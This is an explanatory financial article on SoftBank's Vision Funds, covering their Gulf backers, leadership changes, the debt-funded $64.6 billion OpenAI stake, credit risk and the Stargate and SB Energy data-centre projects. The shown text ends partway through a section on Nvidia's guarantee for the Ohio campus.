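# SoftBank's Vision Funds: who has run them, and Masayoshi Son's bets on superintelligence

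## The Vision Funds: where the money came from and who has run them

SoftBank Group is a Tokyo investment company that Masayoshi Son founded in 1981 and still runs as chairman and chief executive. It owns most of Arm, the British chip designer, and has stakes in telecoms, internet, robotics and energy businesses. Its Japanese mobile operator, SoftBank Corp., is a separately listed subsidiary. Since 2017 SoftBank Group has made most of its investments in young technology companies through two large funds, the Vision Funds. Their chief executive, Alex Clavel (2026), writes in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* that SoftBank's funds had invested $191.6 billion in total by the end of March 2026.

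The two Vision Funds make similar investments but get their money from different sources. Vision Fund 1, launched in 2017, raised nearly $100 billion, most of it from outside investors, especially Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. Vision Fund 2 followed in 2019 and mainly invests SoftBank's own capital, so its gains and losses fall mostly on SoftBank's shareholders. It now holds most of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which makes it a large part of Son's effort to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI), his term for AI far more intelligent than humans. The heads of two SoftBank subsidiaries run the funds. SoftBank Investment Advisers manages the first, and SoftBank Global Advisers manages the second and a smaller group of Latin America funds.

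### The Gulf money and its terms

Vision Fund 1, the largest technology fund anyone had raised, ended up with commitments of about $98.6 billion. Two Gulf governments supplied about three-fifths of that. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, promised $45 billion, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, promised $15 billion. SoftBank, which decided how to invest the money, put up about $33 billion. The remaining $5.5 billion or so came from smaller investors, including Apple, Qualcomm and Foxconn.

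SoftBank took ordinary equity, which receives whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. The outside investors put roughly three-fifths of their money into preferred units and the rest into equity. The preferred units pay a fixed 7% a year and are repaid before the equity. In effect, the outside investors lent SoftBank's side of the fund about $40 billion and also bought a share of any profits.

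A simplified example that ignores fees shows the effect. A $100 billion fund has $40 billion in preferred units and $60 billion in equity. One investor puts $6 billion into preferred units and $4 billion into equity. Another also invests $10 billion but, like SoftBank, holds only equity. Their positions after one year are as follows.

| | Fund gains 20% | Fund loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole fund | $120bn | $80bn |
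| Due to preferred units (principal plus 7%) | $42.8bn | $42.8bn |
| Left for equity | $77.2bn | $37.2bn |
| Mixed investor's $10bn becomes | $11.6bn | $8.9bn |
| All-equity investor's $10bn becomes | $12.9bn | $6.2bn |

The mixed investor makes 16% in the good year and loses 11% in the bad one, while the all-equity investor makes 29% or loses 38%. The preferred units lose nothing unless the fund loses more than 57% of its value, because $42.8 billion is enough to cover them. The fund also has to grow by 2.8% a year before its equity holders make anything. Son had thus magnified his own bet with his partners' money, and SoftBank stood to lose the most if the companies did badly.

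The Gulf investors, PIF and Mubadala, could also reportedly block any investment above $3 billion. In late 2018, Son wanted to put about $16 billion into WeWork, the office-sharing company, and take majority control. Both investors reportedly objected, and in January 2019 SoftBank settled for investing $2 billion from outside the fund.

In October 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that PIF would put another $45 billion into a second fund. But when SoftBank announced Vision Fund 2 in July 2019, hoping to raise $108 billion, neither PIF nor Mubadala was on its list of expected investors. WeWork's attempt to go public failed two months later, the other prospective backers also dropped out, and SoftBank went ahead largely alone. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, has since presented this as a strength. He told analysts in SoftBank Group's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings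 Call* (2026) that investing so much from the company's own balance sheet is "quite rare and unique" among global investment companies.

It is harder to tell how much the Gulf investors have had back, because SoftBank's headline figures combine all investors. Clavel gives distributions of more than $80 billion across all the funds by March 2026, but SoftBank received part of that as an investor in its own funds. Clavel (2025) told shareholders in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* that the funds paid out $11.4 billion in the year to March 2025 alone. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) values third-party interests in the Vision Funds at $23.4 billion on 31 March 2026. That figure covers every investor other than SoftBank, so PIF and Mubadala have at most that much still at stake, and they presumably account for most of it.

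The same accounts show that outside investors now have only a small share of the funds' gains. In the year to March 2026 the Vision Funds contributed ¥6.64 trillion of investment gains (rises in the estimated value of holdings, which SoftBank books as income even when it has sold nothing). Third parties' share of the year's result was ¥535 billion, equal to about 8% of those gains. Nearly all the gains came from Vision Fund 2, in which the Gulf investors did not invest.

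SoftBank has been seeking another $100 billion from Middle Eastern investors, this time to buy companies and rework their operations with AI and robotics, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank seeks $100 billion for AI-refined projects from Middle Eastern investors*.

### Rajeev Misra and the first fund

Rajeev Misra, a former Deutsche Bank executive who joined SoftBank in 2014, helped Son raise the Gulf money. He ran Vision Fund 1 from its launch as chief executive of SoftBank Investment Advisers, and his reputation depends on what the fund did in its first few years, when it spent very fast.

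The hardest test of that period was WeWork, which leased office buildings, refitted them and let them out by the desk. Investors priced it as if it were a technology business. SoftBank and Vision Fund 1 first bought in during 2017, and SoftBank's January 2019 investment valued the company at $47 billion. That summer WeWork published its accounts ahead of a stock market listing. Investors were put off by its losses and its founder's control over the company, and WeWork withdrew the offering in September. SoftBank then organised a rescue worth more than $9 billion, and Son publicly blamed his own judgment. In a SoftBank Group statement in June 2022, the departing executive Michel Combes still counted WeWork's repositioning and eventual stock market listing among his achievements. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, and SoftBank and its funds lost more than $10 billion on it. The funds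 also made some very good investments. Clavel names the food delivery company DoorDash as Vision Fund 1's best, with a gain of $7.3 billion by the time the fund sold its last shares. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was still adding to the funds' gains in the quarter to June 2026. DoorDash's gain alone does not cover the WeWork loss, though part of that loss fell directly on SoftBank rather than on the fund. It also seems wrong to blame Misra alone for the loss, given that Son had wanted to invest so much more.

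A broader setback followed in 2022, when falling technology shares caused a record $23 billion loss. DoorDash itself and Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, were among the holdings that fell. A holding could lose heavily in one year and be the fund's best investment a few years later, which is a reason for caution about any single year's figure, including the recent good ones.

Misra began to leave that same summer. He told Son in Tokyo that he planned to start his own venture, according to people who spoke to Business Standard. The venture, One Investment Management, had backing from Abu Dhabi. *SoftBank Vision Fund co-CEO Misra to leave firm* (2024) recounts that in August 2022 he gave up his posts as corporate officer and executive vice president of the parent company. He remained chief executive of SoftBank Investment Advisers, focusing mainly on the first fund, and became vice chairman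 of SoftBank Global Advisers, which manages the second. Gillian Tan's *SoftBank Appoints Committee to Oversee Its Vision Funds, Including Those in LatAm* reported that Son filled the gap with an executive committee of three. His memo to staff put the committee in charge of Vision Fund 2, the Latin America funds and any future funds. Clavel took charge of the investing teams in the United States and Latin America, Greg Moon those in Europe and Asia, and Navneet Govil the finance, compliance and other support staff.

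### Alex Clavel and the turn to AI

Clavel came from a different part of SoftBank. He joined the company in Tokyo in 2015 after 19 years as an investment banker at Morgan Stanley, and worked mostly on holdings outside the Vision Funds, such as SoftBank's stake in T-Mobile. On 30 June 2022 he became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which oversees some of the group's businesses abroad. In an interview on the funds' website, he described his earlier background as "very risk averse" and said that SoftBank taught him to lean into uncertainty.

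He later became co-chief executive of the funds alongside Misra. On 12 November 2024 SoftBank announced that Misra was leaving and that Clavel would be sole chief executive of both managers. Entrepreneur India's *SoftBank Vision Fund Co-CEO Rajeev Misra Steps Down* (2024) reports Goto as saying that he expected to stay in touch with Misra but that the management relationship was over. Misra may have kept some role, though, because SoftBank Vision Fund's *The Team*, a staff page that already shows Clavel as the only chief executive, still lists Misra as a senior adviser.

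Clavel inherited an organisation that SoftBank had already cut after the 2022 loss, and has shrunk it further. In September 2025, just after the funds' best quarter since June 2021, SoftBank was preparing a third round of job cuts, covering about 20% of a worldwide staff of a little over 280. Outlook Business' *SoftBank May Slash 20% of Vision Fund Staff* connects the cuts to Son's growing concentration on AI. That would explain the timing, because finding and watching a few enormous stakes takes far fewer people than doing the same for hundreds of stakes in young companies.

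Vision Fund 2 first invested in OpenAI in September 2024. In the year to March 2025, the funds made 27 new investments in AI companies, including the data company Databricks and the search company Perplexity. They invested more than $37 billion the following year. Clavel now singles out "physical AI", meaning robots and self-driving machines. The funds have more than 20 investments in this area, with an unrealised value above $8 billion.

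The turn has worked financially so far, on paper. Clavel reports investment gains of $45.9 billion across all the funds for the year to March 2026, of which Vision Fund 2 made $44.7 billion. That lifted Vision Fund 2's total gain since its launch to $21.8 billion, so a year earlier it must have had a cumulative loss of about $23 billion. Over the funds' lifetime, Clavel reports $191.6 billion invested and a "cumulative investment return" of $236.9 billion. That return is evidently total value, including sales, since the comparable figure a year before was $157.3 billion. The funds' lifetime gain is therefore about $45 billion, almost exactly what they gained in the latest year. This means their gains and losses from 2017 to March 2025, including those on DoorDash and WeWork, had roughly cancelled out. All these figures are before tax, expenses and the outside investors' share, and much of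 the recent gain is a revaluation of shares the funds still own.

Govil, the one senior figure who had been at the funds throughout, left in 2026. He had joined SoftBank in 2016, a year before the first fund's launch, and was chief financial officer of SoftBank Investment Advisers. He kept appearing at the group's quarterly results briefings through the losses and changes of leadership. In June, Anton Bridge of Reuters reported Govil's departure, citing an internal memo by Clavel that named no successor. Mark Agne, a former Goldman Sachs trader who had joined SoftBank in 2019 and ran the funds' capital strategies, succeeded him. According to unnamed sources in Sina Finance's *软银选定前高盛交易员掌舵愿景基金财务和技术事务* (2026), a Chinese-language report of 10 July, Agne took over finance and technology, added internal audit and enterprise risk, and kept capital strategies. He represented the Vision Funds at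 the briefing on the April–June results as executive managing partner of both of the funds' management companies.

This is a lot for one person, and the combination is a little uncomfortable. Internal auditors exist partly to check the finance department, so companies usually keep the two apart. Clavel was still chief executive of both managers on 27 July 2026, the date of his latest letter to shareholders.

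### Who decides

Son made the decisions that have shaped the funds, although each manager has an investment committee that formally approves what the funds buy and sell. He pressed for the WeWork investment and appointed the 2022 executive committee himself, and Bridge calls the OpenAI stake Son's "oversized bet". SoftBank owns both managers, and its executives now make little distinction between the funds' purposes and the parent company's. Goto told analysts that the group's investment strategy is more or less its business strategy, and Clavel describes the funds as central to SoftBank's plan to become the leading supplier of ASI.

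Vision Fund 1's two Gulf investors could refuse its largest deals, which limited Son's control. Vision Fund 2 has no outside investor with comparable influence. For that fund, Son answers to SoftBank's board and its shareholders, of whom he is the largest.

Son also has a personal stake in the second fund, through a co-investment programme SoftBank disclosed in 2021 that gave him a 17.25% interest in Vision Fund 2's equity. He did not pay cash upfront but owed SoftBank the price, with interest, and the fund's losses in 2022 left him billions of dollars in debt to the company he runs. SoftBank argues that a chief executive who shares in the losses will choose investments more carefully. But Son has influence over which company goes into which fund, and so over the value of his own interest. An ordinary shareholder would also have had to pay upfront. How much of the OpenAI gain reaches him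 depends on which of the fund's holdings the programme covers.

### Succession and Rene Haas

Son long said that he would hand over the company in his sixties. Nikesh Arora, a former Google executive, became SoftBank's president and presumed successor, but left in June 2016 after Son decided to stay for another five to ten years. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reports that Son, then 68, told the annual shareholders' meeting on 24 June 2026 that he intended to stay for another 10 to 15 years. The Business Times' *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son scraps plan to retire in his sixties* (2026) reports that he now wants to make SoftBank the world's leading company in AI-powered robotics.

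Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm and a member of SoftBank Group's board, has risen furthest under Son. On 21 April 2026 he also became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, the post Clavel had taken up in 2022. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Taps Arm CEO for Bigger Role in Masa's Pivot to Chips* (2026) ties the appointment to Son's push into AI chips. SoftBank owns almost 90% of Arm and has bought two other chipmakers, Ampere and Graphcore, and Haas's task is to get such companies working together. On 23 November Arm announced, in a release TechPowerUp carried as *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*, that Haas had agreed to stay through 2033 and would become vice chairman of SoftBank Group on 1 December. The new title makes him an obvious candidate to succeed Son, but neither company has called him the heir, and his contract could well expire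 while Son is still in charge.

The Vision Funds do not appear to report to Haas. Before his appointment in April, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that he was not expected to run the funds or the energy business (Akanksha Khushi, *Arm CEO Haas in line to lead much of parent SoftBank's international*, 2026). SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Announces Expanded Role for Rene Haas; Continues as Arm CEO* (2026) is consistent with that report, limiting his unit to "certain international subsidiaries" and his coordinating role to semiconductors and AI. In 2022 SoftBank described that unit and the Vision Funds as separate arms that together covered its business outside Japan. Three months after Haas took over the unit, Clavel was still signing the shareholders' letter as head of both fund managers. A vice chairman of the parent could in principle also have authority over the funds, but Arm's announcement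 of the post does not mention them.

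## The $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI

Between September 2024 and October 2026, Vision Fund 2 paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. That is roughly twice what SoftBank paid for all of Arm in 2016. The fund owns the shares, but SoftBank itself raised most of the money, largely by borrowing.

| Date | Vision Fund 2 paid | OpenAI's valuation before the new money | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
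| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2bn | about $150bn | $2.2bn |
| April 2025 | $7.5bn | $260bn | $9.7bn |
| Other purchases, by February 2026 | $2.4bn | probably $500bn | $12.1bn |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5bn | $260bn | $34.6bn |
| 1 April 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $44.6bn |
| 1 July 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $54.6bn |
| 1 October 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $64.6bn |

### The terms

SoftBank made its first large commitment on 31 March 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its investors' profits were capped. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second, larger payment would drop from $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI did not replace that arrangement by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026.

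OpenAI finished reorganising in October 2025 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. SoftBank then paid in full in December. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that the payment brought its stake to about 11% and that co-investors contributed another $11 billion.

The wait benefited SoftBank because the agreement had fixed the price in March. In October, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, so SoftBank made its biggest single payment at well below that price. SoftBank also bought shares in the employees' sale, which probably accounts for most of the $2.4 billion of other purchases in the table.

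The 2026 investment was simpler. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes an agreement on 27 February to pay $30 billion in three equal parts, the later of which would come sooner if OpenAI went public before they were due. The completed funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money. SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company, compared with about 10% for the $30 billion it paid in 2025 under the March agreement.

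### What the stake gives SoftBank

SoftBank has disclosed no board seat, veto or special voting rights in OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. SoftBank's clearest influence was a temporary power in 2025 to hold back $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise. For any other influence, it has to rely on its business ties with OpenAI. This is a weak position for such a large investor, and weaker than that of PIF and Mubadala in Vision Fund 1, who could block the largest deals.

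SoftBank's shares from the 2025 agreement carry a "1x liquidation preference". If OpenAI were sold or wound up, SoftBank would recover what it paid for them before ordinary shareholders received anything. SoftBank has been hoping for OpenAI to go public, but all its preferred shares would then turn into ordinary ones and lose this protection.

### How SoftBank paid

SoftBank funded its 2025 payments to OpenAI with loans and asset sales. It planned to borrow the April payment from Mizuho and other banks. In October it sold its entire stake in Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, for $5.83 billion, enough for about a quarter of the December payment. Son said later that year that he had not wanted to sell a single share, but needed the money for OpenAI and other investments. SoftBank also sold T-Mobile shares.

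In 2026 SoftBank relied much more on debt, starting with a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company intends to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks as the lenders. They made $40 billion available until March 2027 without collateral. SoftBank drew $10 billion for each of the first two instalments and another $10 billion separately.

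SoftBank also tried to arrange a margin loan, which is a loan secured on shares, against its OpenAI stake. If the shares fall, a lender normally demands more collateral, and sells the shares if the borrower cannot provide it. That is difficult with an unlisted company, whose shares have no daily price and few ready buyers. In May 2026 SoftBank cut the amount it sought from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders were wary, according to a headline carried by 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). It seems to have eventually borrowed some money against the stake, since Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026) mentions loans backed by both its Arm and its OpenAI holdings.

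SoftBank decided to repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early (SoftBank, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026). SoftBank did not name the source of the money. A ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) bond for Japanese individuals that month could have covered about a quarter. The bond pays 4.75% a year, the highest rate on SoftBank's regular corporate bonds in 17 years (Seo, *SoftBank Group Corp. Issues Japan’s Largest-Ever Corporate Bond*, 2026). The rest presumably came from other loans and asset sales.

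About nine days after the repayment, SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of dollar and euro bonds, the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. (Rating agencies consider high-yield, or "junk", bonds riskier than investment grade.) The money paid for the final OpenAI instalment. The Gulf Times report gives the following terms.

| Amount | Term | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 3½ years | 8.625% |
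| $4.5bn | 5½ years | 9.25% |
| $4.5bn | 7½ years | 9.75% |
| €500m | 4 years | 7.125% |
| €500m | 6 years | 8% |

Interest on these bonds comes to about $1 billion a year. SoftBank's borrowing costs have risen quickly. It paid between 2.125% and 5.25% on a similar sale in 2021, and 7.625% to 8.5% on the dollar bonds it sold in April 2026, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*. An investment financed at 9.75% has to double in seven and a half years to cover the debt and compounded interest. In Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026), Clavel called the rate "still very reasonable" given how much OpenAI had already gained. But that gain was on shares SoftBank had bought earlier at lower prices, while the September money bought shares at the $730 billion valuation.

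### Credit ratings and the debt limit

The rating agency S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. On 16 July 2026 it kept that rating and raised the outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). S&P's Makiko Yoshimura wrote in September that Arm's strong share price had supported SoftBank's credit quality despite the delay to OpenAI's listing. Japanese agencies often rate Japanese companies more generously, and Japan Credit Rating Agency gave an A to the bonds described in SoftBank's *Issuance of the 68th and 69th Unsecured Straight Corporate Bonds* (2026).

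SoftBank limits its debt using a ratio it calls loan-to-value, which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. The ratio was 13% at the end of June 2026, according to Huxiu's *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (2026). If SoftBank's debt stayed the same, its holdings could lose 48% of their value before the ratio reached 25%. Arm and OpenAI make up about three-quarters of the holdings, so if both halved in value and nothing else changed, the ratio would be about 21%.

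That margin looks comfortable, but SoftBank has put another $20 billion into OpenAI since June, mostly with borrowed money. The ratio also leaves out the debt of subsidiaries that finance themselves, such as SoftBank Corp. SoftBank Group's financial report shows that the whole group had ¥24.7 trillion ($154 billion) of interest-bearing debt on 31 March 2026, up 37% in a year, and that its finance costs rose by a third to ¥772 billion.

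### What OpenAI did for Vision Fund 2

By the end of March 2026, the fund had paid $34.6 billion for OpenAI shares that Clavel valued at $79.6 billion, a gain of $45.0 billion. The fund as a whole had gained only $21.8 billion since its launch, so its other investments had together lost about $23.2 billion.

The fund had been down by almost the same amount, $22.9 billion, a year earlier. Its OpenAI stake had cost only $2.2 billion at that point, so it cannot have affected the total much. The other investments must therefore have roughly broken even during the year, with OpenAI supplying practically the whole $44.7 billion gain. The group's accounts broadly match Clavel's dollar figures. They convert the Vision Funds' yen gains for the year to $41.5 billion, compared with $45.9 billion in his letter. The difference is partly because the accounts use the exchange rate on the last day of the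 year, when the yen was weaker than its average for the year.

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so these gains are based on SoftBank's own quarterly estimates. The March figure equals 10.9% of $730 billion, so SoftBank evidently used the price it had negotiated as a buyer in the February agreement. Other investors also paid that price, so it reflects more than SoftBank's own opinion, but nobody has shown that a stake this large could be sold for that much.

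The gain has not grown since then. SoftBank valued the stake at $99.6 billion on 30 September, according to *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls* (Faisal, 2026). That was $20 billion more than in March, but SoftBank had paid $20 billion for new shares in between. Without another rise in OpenAI's share price to offset charges on data-centre equipment, the group made its first quarterly loss in nearly two years, as *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (Dow Jones, 2026) reported in November.

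Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation moves the value of a 13% stake by $13 billion. The next table shows the stake's value at several valuations, ignoring the liquidation preference and tax.

| OpenAI's valuation | Value of a 13% stake | Gain or loss on $64.6bn |
|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $52bn | –$12.6bn |
| $500bn | $65bn | +$0.4bn |
| $850bn | $110.5bn | +$45.9bn |
| $1,250bn | $162.5bn | +$97.9bn |
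| $1,400bn | $182bn | +$117.4bn |

SoftBank would lose money, before interest, if OpenAI fell below about $500 billion, or roughly 40% below its last completed funding round.

The Vision Funds' other AI holdings are small by comparison. The funds invested slightly more than $37 billion in the year to March 2026, $32.4 billion of it in OpenAI. Besides Databricks and Perplexity, they own shares in Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor has also chaired OpenAI's board. Other recent purchases include Cast AI, which automates cloud computing operations, and Emergent, whose users build software by describing what they want.

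### OpenAI's next valuation and its listing

OpenAI has been negotiating a new round of at least $30 billion with investors including the Abu Dhabi firm MGX. 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026) gives a rumoured valuation of up to $1.4 trillion before the new money. Huxiu had reported in October that OpenAI had already lowered its target from that figure to $1.25 trillion because some investors hesitated, and that SoftBank was in talks to take part. Either price would give SoftBank another very large paper gain. If SoftBank invested, it would again help set the price at which it values the OpenAI shares it already owns.

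A stock market listing would test the price better and make it easier for SoftBank to sell shares. OpenAI had been preparing one for as early as September 2026 but put it off. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing this year, citing concerns about AI safety.

### The critics and SoftBank's reply

The most common criticism is that SoftBank has bet too much on too few companies. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, told Reuters that SoftBank used to spread its bets across the roulette table: "Now it's red or black, either lose everything or gain everything." Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors recommends betting against SoftBank's shares. Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights, who calculated the three-quarters figure for Arm and OpenAI, warned that SoftBank's cash flow had come under strain. SoftBank has to pay interest on its debt every year, but its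 OpenAI shares produce no cash until it sells them.

Investors have become more worried since the autumn. By 5 December, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt against default cost about $585,000 a year, the most since August 2009 and about twice the cost in June. SoftBank's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months and nearly 20% below the company's own expectations for the quarter. Competition is behind much of this shortfall. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), its rival Anthropic had revenue of $11.5 billion in April–June, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, and passed an annualised $65 billion in July. Anthropic's figures include sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI's do not. OpenAI also competes with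 cheaper Chinese developers, and with Google and the other large cloud companies, which can pay for AI out of their existing profits.

However, two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. OpenAI started 2026 with annualised revenue of about $20 billion, so it has still grown two and a half times in eleven months. SoftBank's case depends on this growth continuing. Clavel says SoftBank borrowed largely because it did not want to sell assets it expects to keep rising in value, and that its gains on OpenAI far exceed the losses on the funds' 2021 investments. The second claim fits Vision Fund 2's figures, which show a gain on OpenAI nearly twice the loss on everything else.

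SoftBank could also sell other holdings, as it did with Nvidia and T-Mobile, but a very large sale would probably have to be of Arm shares. Selling a big block of them would tend to push down Arm's share price and reduce the value of the shares SoftBank kept. S&P also cited Arm's share price in support of SoftBank's credit.

Dan Baker of Morningstar, who is more optimistic, told Reuters that if AI takes over much of the work now done by human brains, it is hard to see SoftBank's investments not being very successful. This seems right about Arm, whose designs many competing AI companies can use. It is less convincing about OpenAI, because Anthropic or Google could earn most of the money even if AI transforms work. SoftBank at least has more time to see whether its OpenAI investment succeeds, because it has replaced a loan due in March 2027 with longer-term debt, and $9 billion of the September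 bonds are not due until 2032 or later.

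## Stargate and SoftBank's data centres

On 21 January 2025 Son joined President Donald Trump, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle to announce a new company called Stargate. It planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, Son would be chairman, SoftBank would be responsible for finance and OpenAI would be responsible for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle, a software and cloud company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI.

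Mubadala, a major backer of Vision Fund 1, founded MGX in 2024 with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Abu Dhabi's government was therefore backing Son again, this time through MGX.

Nearly two years later, the data centres named Stargate are running about 0.8 GW of a planned 10 GW of computing capacity. All of the running capacity is in Abilene, Texas, where SoftBank owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

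### Who is building what

In practice, Stargate has become a name for OpenAI's data-centre projects, which various companies finance and build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveys the seven US sites under way in April and does not list the joint venture as the developer or hardware owner of any of them. According to S&P Global (2025), even the first $100 billion was said to include existing projects, such as the one in Abilene. Construction there had begun in spring 2024.

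The table shows those seven sites and the Pike County campus, which OpenAI leased in August 2026. The planned power figures cover each whole facility, including cooling. Most other capacity figures in this section are for "IT power", the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, which is typically about a fifth to a third lower.

| Site | Developer | Who provides the chips | Planned power | Latest known state |
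|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Probably all running, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Nothing running, July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | First building's frame complete, October 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations, February 2026 |
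| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations, March 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | Nothing running, November 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, February 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | OpenAI | about 10 GW | Construction not started, November 2026 |

The New Mexico campus is typical of the Oracle sites. STACK develops the campus with borrowed money, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. SoftBank has no visible role in the project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 1.75 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, at a cost of $66.3 billion.

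Abilene works the same way and is much further along. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW and its cost to $31.2 billion. That cost is less than a third of what the partners said they would start spending immediately, although a good deal has also gone into unfinished sites. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

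SoftBank has not published its percentage share of the joint venture. Press reports in January 2025 said that it and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion. In April 2026 SoftBank was developing two of the seven Stargate sites, which accounted for an estimated 16% or less of the power planned across all seven. Pike County would raise SoftBank's share of planned power to nearly 60%, but none of the capacity running so far is at its sites.

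The Lordstown site has fared worst. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the partners expected it to open in 2026. It is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment, and the town has since banned future data centres.

### SB Energy

SoftBank's main data centre builder is SB Energy, a US subsidiary that until recently developed solar farms and batteries. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in it, and the investment firm Ares added $800 million, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI also chose SB Energy to build and run the Milam County site.

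According to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, SB Energy owns the land and both buildings there and rents them to an OpenAI affiliate under 15-year "triple-net" leases, in which the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. OpenAI supplies its own servers and chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* instead lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips, in line with the plans announced in 2025. Baxtel's newer account is probably right, because SB Energy's prospectus also says that customers provide the servers and chips.

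SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares on preset terms, to secure it as a tenant. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026, eleven times what OpenAI had invested in January. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that SB Energy will account for them as a discount on OpenAI's rent.

SB Energy had no data centre in operation yet, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the prospectus dated 19 November. It had 0.8 GW of IT capacity under construction, including a 50 MW campus called Cosmos for SoftBank's own use, and another 8 GW under contract in Ohio. Almost all of its $177 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from selling power.

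### The Ohio campus

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. SoftBank's SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports plans for at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 MW of computing should start in 2028, and construction should last until 2032.

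Japan is funding the project's power supply under a trade deal with the United States, and the US government will control that supply, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. SB Energy has to finance the buildings, and OpenAI has to provide the chips. An early estimate in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) put the whole project above $500 billion including chips, as much as the original Stargate promise.

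SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion over about six years on all its contracted projects, mostly this one, and to collect about $439 billion from them. At the end of September it had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash, so it will have to borrow heavily.

Spread evenly over 20 years, the $439 billion in rent is about $22 billion a year. If SB Energy had no other costs and the buildings were worth nothing at the end, that would repay $176 billion at an interest rate of up to about 11%. The real limit is somewhat lower, because SB Energy has to pay for each building before it can collect rent on it.

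### Who loses if OpenAI leaves

Nvidia is helping SB Energy to borrow more cheaply by guaranteeing part of the campus's value. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW of IT power, a little over half the site. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out the order of events from Nvidia's regulatory filing:

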